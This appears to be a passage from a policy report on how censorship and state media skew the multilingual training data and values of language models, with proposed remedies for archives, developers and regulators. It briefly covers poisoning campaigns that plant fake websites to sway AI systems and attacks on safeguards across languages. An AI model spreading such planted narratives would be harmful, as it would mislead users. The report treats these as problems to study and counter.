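The surveys also leave out some subjects that a government considers sensitive, so there are no national answers on them to compare with a model's. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* reports that the Chinese version of the World Values Survey left out questions about elections and civil war. In Iran, the survey did not ask about prostitution or casual sex.

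For example, survey respondents in China report much more trust in institutions than the world average, and GPT-5.4 failed to predict this when Wedgwood and colleagues asked it how a Chinese person would answer. A developer could treat the failure as an error and train the model to express more trust. This would make the model represent the respondents better if they were sincere, but if many were answering cautiously, it would teach the model to repeat what the government wants to hear.

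### The risk of imposing American values

The opposite worry is that developers who correct for censorship will replace state-approved views with American ones. The correlations with American respondents suggest that this has partly happened already, intentionally or not. A Chinese user who asks how to treat an elderly parent may reasonably want advice that takes Chinese family life into account.

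Piper rejects the idea that a model should always follow local opinion. She thinks a model is right to give daughters and sons an equal claim to education, and she doesn't want developers to train a sexist one for people who disagree. She also values people in different countries getting similar answers, because it gives them a shared reality. Her argument is strongest where local opinion would deny some people basic rights. It is less helpful on questions where decent people differ, such as how much weight to give to duty or good manners.

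*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* asks who should decide such cases, and proposes an international minimum standard like the one the Geneva Conventions set for the treatment of prisoners of war. It also warns that users in authoritarian countries could face persecution if they repeat a model's views in public. That danger is a reason for a model to warn users, but hardly a reason to adopt the government's opinion.

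Developers can make some corrections without choosing between cultures. For example, they can restore the facts about a censored protest without deciding how obedient children should be. A model can also describe what people in a country tend to believe without endorsing it. Wedgwood and colleagues found that three of the four models came closer to survey answers when asked to predict what people in a country believe than when asked to play a person from that country. The predictions were weakest on institutional trust and democracy, where censorship is most likely to matter.

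### How post-training sets values

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how each training stage changes the values that models express. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral.

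Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration.

Standard preference training usually changed the models less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar positions. One method, though, raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, preference training could reshape the values that fine-tuning had set.

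So the people who choose the example answers strongly influence a model's values. This could explain why models from different countries sound alike, if their developers use similar examples. But the experiment used English data, so it can't show whether the examples also changed the models' values in Russian or Chinese. It also started after pretraining and didn't test how censored text would have changed the result.

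### Does English training carry over?

Researchers have found that refusal of harmful requests transfers between languages, but only partly. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a method that finds the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, then adjusts the model's weights to strengthen it. An adjustment based on English prompts made every model tested refuse more harmful requests in Arabic, and one based on Arabic prompts helped in English. The size of the effect varied between models.

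*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers an explanation. Safe behaviour in each language depends on a small set of connections across the model's layers, and languages share some of them. Languages with less training text were safer if they shared more of these connections with languages such as English. They also lost more safety when the researchers switched off the shared connections, which is good evidence that the connections cause some of the transfer.

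Developers have tried several ways to make models safer in languages other than English, with mixed results. One is to translate each request into English and check it there, but *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can lose the harmful intent. Another is to train a model on a second model's refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that ambiguous examples in such training raised the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards by up to 16.6 percentage points.

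The idea that political and moral values transfer in the same way is mostly conjecture. Almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse to help with a bombing in any language, but people disagree about how far to trust a government. The experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that transfer has limits, since the slant from scripted Chinese news survived instruction training almost entirely in English.

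Successful transfer could explain why models give similar survey answers across languages, but so could English text in pretraining. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask a base model and its finished version the same survey questions in English, Chinese, Russian and Persian, then fine-tune one copy of the base model per language on the same example answers. If English examples changed the Persian answers as much as Persian examples did, that would be direct evidence of transfer.

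### Feedback from users behind a ban

Banning chatbots could affect post-training by changing who uses the chatbots. *LLMs and Cultural Values* mentions that China, Russia and Italy have prohibited certain models, at least temporarily. A company can have the same effect by refusing to serve a country. If people there can't use a chatbot, they can't rate its answers or complain that it has misunderstood local politics, and their questions can't be used to train the next model.

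None of the sources discussed here measures how much feedback developers lose this way, or how that loss affects a model's values. A ban does not cut off every speaker of a language. Anthropic's sample included conversations in Russian and Chinese, and WildChat contains many in Chinese. These users may live abroad or use a VPN, so their opinions could differ from those of people who live under the ban and obey it.

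When a country bans a chatbot, speakers of its language who live abroad could supply most of the feedback in that language. Suppose 80 million speakers live in the country and 20 million live abroad, and 3% of the first group and 30% of the second use the chatbot. It then has 2.4 million users inside the country and 6 million outside. If every user gives the same amount of feedback, people abroad supply 71% of it, although they are only 20% of the speakers.

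Whether this changes a model's values depends on how the developer uses the feedback. Results from Bhatia and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference ratings may have little effect when both answers take similar positions. Missing users could matter more if the developer collects example questions from conversations, or asks people to choose between answers that disagree. But when the developer collects questions, the developer or another model often writes the example answers, so the missing users would have influenced the subjects the model trains on more than the opinions it learns. A company could test this by training two copies of a model on Russian-language feedback from its own records, one with ratings from users inside Russia and the other with the same number of ratings from users elsewhere.

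## What developers, archives and governments can do

Archives, developers and governments can each try to reduce the effects of censorship on language models, at stages from collecting web pages to generating answers. Nobody has tested most of these remedies by training otherwise identical models with and without them, so the case for them rests mainly on measurements of the problem.

### Crawling from more places

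A crawler in Hong Kong could probably reach more of the Chinese web than one in Europe. In Brussee's test, about 40% more Chinese government sites opened from Hong Kong than from the Netherlands. To crawl from extra locations, an archive would have to pay for servers there and merge the results.

But the pages gained by crawling from Hong Kong would be government pages. A foreign crawler can already reach blocked outlets that publish from servers abroad. The added pages might therefore help a model answer questions about a Chinese county's budget, but also make its answers about the Communist Party slightly more favourable.

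Most failures in Brussee's test were time-outs, and a crawler that gets the page over a better connection probably isn't overriding anyone's decision to block it. A site that returns "Forbidden" to every foreign address is a harder case. American courts have not settled on a simple rule. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a federal court in California let a claim under computer-crime law proceed against a company that had switched IP addresses to keep scraping a site that had blocked it. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court thought that scraping public pages probably did not break the same law. Neither case involved a site that blocks foreign visitors.

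An archive that borrowed home connections in Russia or Iran could also get their owners into trouble with the police. It would have to disguise its crawler, whereas Common Crawl identifies its crawler openly. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), describes its registry for publishers who want to opt out and its part in drafting AIPREF, a standard for stating how others may use a site's content. An organisation that asks publishers to trust it with their opt-outs can't easily evade other kinds of block. It could still request pages openly from several countries and store every response, so that researchers could at least count the missing pages.

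### Finding and labelling neglected languages

Common Crawl fetches each month's pages from a database of known addresses. According to Waight and colleagues, it built this database from the defunct search engine Blekko, sitemaps and known domains. A small site that none of these sources lists has little chance of getting into the archive. The starting addresses that Common Crawl now collects in languages other than English could improve that chance considerably.

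The crawler's text also needs the right language label. Common Crawl's benchmark *CommonLID* (2026) gives examples of pages that existing classifiers mislabelled. One system labelled a Chinese reference to a report on a Taiwanese national park as Hebrew. A developer who trusted that label would put the page in the Hebrew corpus instead of the Chinese one. The benchmark took nearly two years to make, with help from language groups such as Masakhane and SEACrowd.

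Reducing these errors requires better classifiers, because a benchmark only measures them. The gains will probably be larger for languages with little text than for Russian or Chinese. Better labels won't reduce slant, because they recover both state and independent text.

### Saving text before it disappears

An archive has to save an outlet's articles while they are still online. At the rate seen on the German university sites, half of a site's addresses disappear in 2.2 years, even without censorship. Russian outlets face extra pressure, and OSW expects the government's measures to significantly reduce the reach of independent media.

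With little effort, an exiled newspaper can improve the chance that its reporting reaches a corpus by publishing a sitemap, serving its articles as plain HTML and admitting CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Among influence operations, a sitemap helped the Pravda network, while loading text with scripts kept Glassbridge's articles out of Common Crawl.

It also gives that reporting away. An outlet that depends on subscriptions may reasonably refuse unless a developer or a public fund pays for the text. Foreign governments could provide the money, but that would give censors an excuse to call the archive foreign propaganda.

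A permanent copy can also endanger people. If someone deletes a post about a protest after the police begin making arrests, their wish to remove it matters more than its value as training data for a future language model. An archive of blocked media therefore needs a quick way to remove names or whole pages, even though each removal loses some of the text the archive was set up to preserve. The archive could also keep sensitive material for researchers but leave it out of the files offered for training.

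### Filtering by domain

DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and removing harmful material before training, because removing it later costs more. A company can drop a website from a chatbot's search results at any time, but DFRLab says that only a full retraining removes text a model has already learned. The claim about retraining is probably too strong, since further training can change a model's answers. But Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model.

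The simplest filter is a list of state domains. It would do very little in Chinese, because about 88% of the documents that matched state-coordinated media came from outside the known government and news sites. The figures from the matching study allow a rough estimate of what such a filter would achieve:

- The known sites supplied 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX.
- They supplied 12.2% of the matched documents. Since matched documents were 1.64% of the corpus, that is 0.20% of the corpus.
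- Removing the sites would leave matched documents as 1.44 out of every 92.36 remaining, or 1.56%.

A developer who used the list would therefore delete one Chinese document in 13 to reduce the share that match the scripts from 1.64% to 1.56%. About 97% of the deleted documents would not match. The list includes commercial news sites, so a list of only government sites would delete fewer documents, but it would also catch fewer matches.

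Domain lists also go out of date. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under sanctions. The documents describe a plan to influence AI systems and search engines with a network of fake websites and Wikipedia clones. A domain list would not include a new clone until somebody noticed it and added it.

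### Filtering by text

A developer could instead match the text itself, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese. This would find copies on any site, but it needs a collection of known scripts in each language, and building one for Russian or Persian would take a lot of work.

Matching also detects shared wording whether or not the writer supports the government. Waight and colleagues note that news outlets outside China sometimes quote scripted articles, and a filter could delete those reports too. People don't always agree on what counts as copying. The two assistants who checked the matches gave the same answer for 88.2% of pairs.

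Deleting every match would remove facts as well as slant. For the most affected political keyword, nearly a quarter of the documents were matches. Some of those pages presumably record appointments, new laws and the dates of meetings, for which state outlets may be the main source. Removing them could leave the model with no account of some events instead of a one-sided one.

Down-weighting is less drastic. If state text makes up a share s of the documents on a topic, and the developer gives each state document a weight w and every other document a weight of 1, its share of the training becomes

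ws / (ws + 1 − s)

With s = 0.24, a weight of 0.5 lowers the state share to about 14%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to about 3%. But if s = 1, the share stays at 100% for any weight above zero, because down-weighting can't add accounts that the corpus lacks.

Developers could also keep the text and label it, for example by adding a line to each document that names its publisher. A model might then learn that a claim comes from Xinhua. This addresses Waight and colleagues' fear that models make government messages seem objective by separating them from their source. However, they did not test labels, and a label based on the website would misidentify the source of Party text on a machine manufacturer's site.

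### Who decides what counts as state text

These filters all require someone to define state text. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they oppose. They define their own term by whether a government scripts or selects the text, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

Government funding would be a worse test for what to remove, because it would cover not only RT but also BBC Persian and Radio Farda. Chatbots in Gazzetta's audit relied heavily on such foreign-funded outlets, so a developer who removed all government-funded outlets could make the Persian corpus more dependent on media that Tehran licenses.

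A binding list written by a government would be similar in form to China's rules on training data, whatever the government's intentions. A voluntary list is easier to defend, particularly if the developer publishes the criteria and lets outlets appeal. But publication also lets the owners of covert sites see which addresses they need to replace.

### Adding independent text

Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mainly where credible information is scarce, which suggests adding text as well as removing it. The new text should be in the affected language, because scripted news had the most effect on answers in its own language and independent reporting probably would too. Reporting from Taiwan in traditional characters might also help with answers in simplified Chinese, since the effect of scripted news spread readily between the two scripts.

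Balancing state text with independent text can take many new documents. If a corpus has 90 state documents and 10 independent ones on a topic, the developer needs 80 more independent documents to make the two equal. The developer could instead include each of the existing ten nine times. This requires no new writing, but models memorise repeated text more readily, so any mistakes in those ten documents would also gain weight.

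Translating English reporting into Persian or Russian would be cheaper than paying local journalists, but it would add more of an outlook that models already seem to have too much of, since their survey answers closely match those of Americans. Exiled journalists are a better source of suppressed facts, but they don't represent opinion in their home countries, and their writing can't show what people there would think without censorship.

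### Answering from several languages

A chatbot could answer a question in several languages, compare the results and then reply in the user's language. Using four languages would take roughly four times as much computing. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), a set of 23 audits from September 2026, gives examples of how this approach might help and how it might fail.

The audits covered Russian interference in France. All three French answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left out attacks on prospective candidates for the 2027 election, but its English, Russian and German answers included them. Combining answers from different languages would have filled that gap.

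A majority vote across languages could select a wrong answer, though. In two of three rounds without web search, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. The annulment happened, so a majority vote in those rounds would have rejected the correct answer. It is safer to treat disagreement between languages as a reason to check the facts than to assume that the most common answer is correct.

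Answers in different languages can agree on the facts but use a term differently. xAI's Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian in its Ukrainian answers and rejected the label in its French ones, although the answers in both languages mentioned the party's ties to Russia. The French answers used a narrower meaning of the term. Showing both answers would let the user judge, whereas forcing a single answer would hide a real difference in usage.

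Developers could also make a model's answers agree across languages through hidden translation or extensive fine-tuning. Waight and colleagues warn that this would leave the influence of state media in place. It would also make that influence harder to measure, because most of their tests of commercial models depend on differences between languages. Auditors would then have to compare one model with another. In one such comparison, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the prompts, in both Chinese and English.

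### Exclusion lists and source labels in search

GDI proposes that chatbots exclude hostile state sites from their searches, using a list updated as new sites appear. Excluding sites this way is much cheaper than retraining a model, but GDI's small test on Claude found no clear effect on the chatbot's answers.

The results for Mistral, the other model in the test, are a further reason for doubt. GDI saw Claude read TASS, RT and Sputnik but never saw Mistral do so, yet Mistral presented contested claims as true more often. How a model describes a claim may therefore matter more than whether it opens a state website. GDI considers state sources acceptable if the answer names them and gives the context.

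A list aimed only at covert networks would have missed most of the citations of hostile-state sources found in the largest audit of the problem. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, which developers can easily identify.

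These state-owned sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so better alternatives should usually exist. The answers were generally factual but seldom identified a source as state-owned. A short label beside the link would correct that without removing the source. The label would help less when the chatbot cites nothing. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

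Russian answers about Sweden's 2026 election had a similar rate (20.9%), and the Latvian rate did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. This is encouraging because developers control retrieval directly. The rates varied a lot between assistants, which suggests that some companies could improve by copying others.

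### Audits in every language

A company that tests its chatbot only in English can miss most of this. In Policy Genome's audits, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones. Their presence in the results does not prove that the model used them.

Agreement between languages does not show that a model is accurate, because it can give the same wrong answer in every language. Policy Genome therefore checks facts separately from language differences. It also found no meaningful difference between languages for seven models on two questions about American elections, so a short audit on the wrong subjects could miss a model's problems. Good audits need local questions, fluent reviewers and repeated runs, which cost more with each added language.

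### What the EU requires developers to disclose

Auditors could explain more of what they find if they knew what a model was trained on. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and to name the crawlers and the period of collection. Developers must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, though small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains instead.

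One stated purpose is to help other companies judge how diverse the data is, so they can protect linguistic and cultural diversity. But the template does not cover the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as a trade secret. Developers report the total amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges. They do not have to report pages that a chatbot reads through live search, unless they also use those pages to train the model.

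A reader could therefore learn that a developer scraped Xinhua, but not what share of the Chinese text came from there. The domain list would also miss much of the state text on other sites, many of which may be too small to reach the top 10%. The list covers only pages scraped by the developer or on its behalf, so a developer that used a ready-made public corpus might only have to name it. If the corpus is open, as FineWeb2 is, its name would be more useful than a domain list, because anyone can search the text.

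Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model. The AI Office, which supervises the rule, could not begin enforcing it until August 2026, and models already on the market when the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The large companies may have published summaries since the search.

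Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss Apertus models scored highest for transparency, at 92.9%, and Phi-4 scored lowest, at 33.3%. These scores measure how well a developer completed the form, so a reader may still be unable to tell how much Persian text a high-scoring model learned from. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, described the languages and regions in its data, including Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, but its makers put this in an optional comments field.

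The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a developer used particular works, but the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a given domain. An exiled newspaper could use this to find out whether a developer collected its articles, though the developer does not have to answer.

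The form would be much more useful here if developers also reported the approximate amount of text and the largest domains for each major language. Giving broad ranges would reveal little about how companies build their models, which they might object to disclosing. Researchers could then see whether a model's Persian text came mostly from Tehran, from London or from translated English, and choose their audit questions accordingly.
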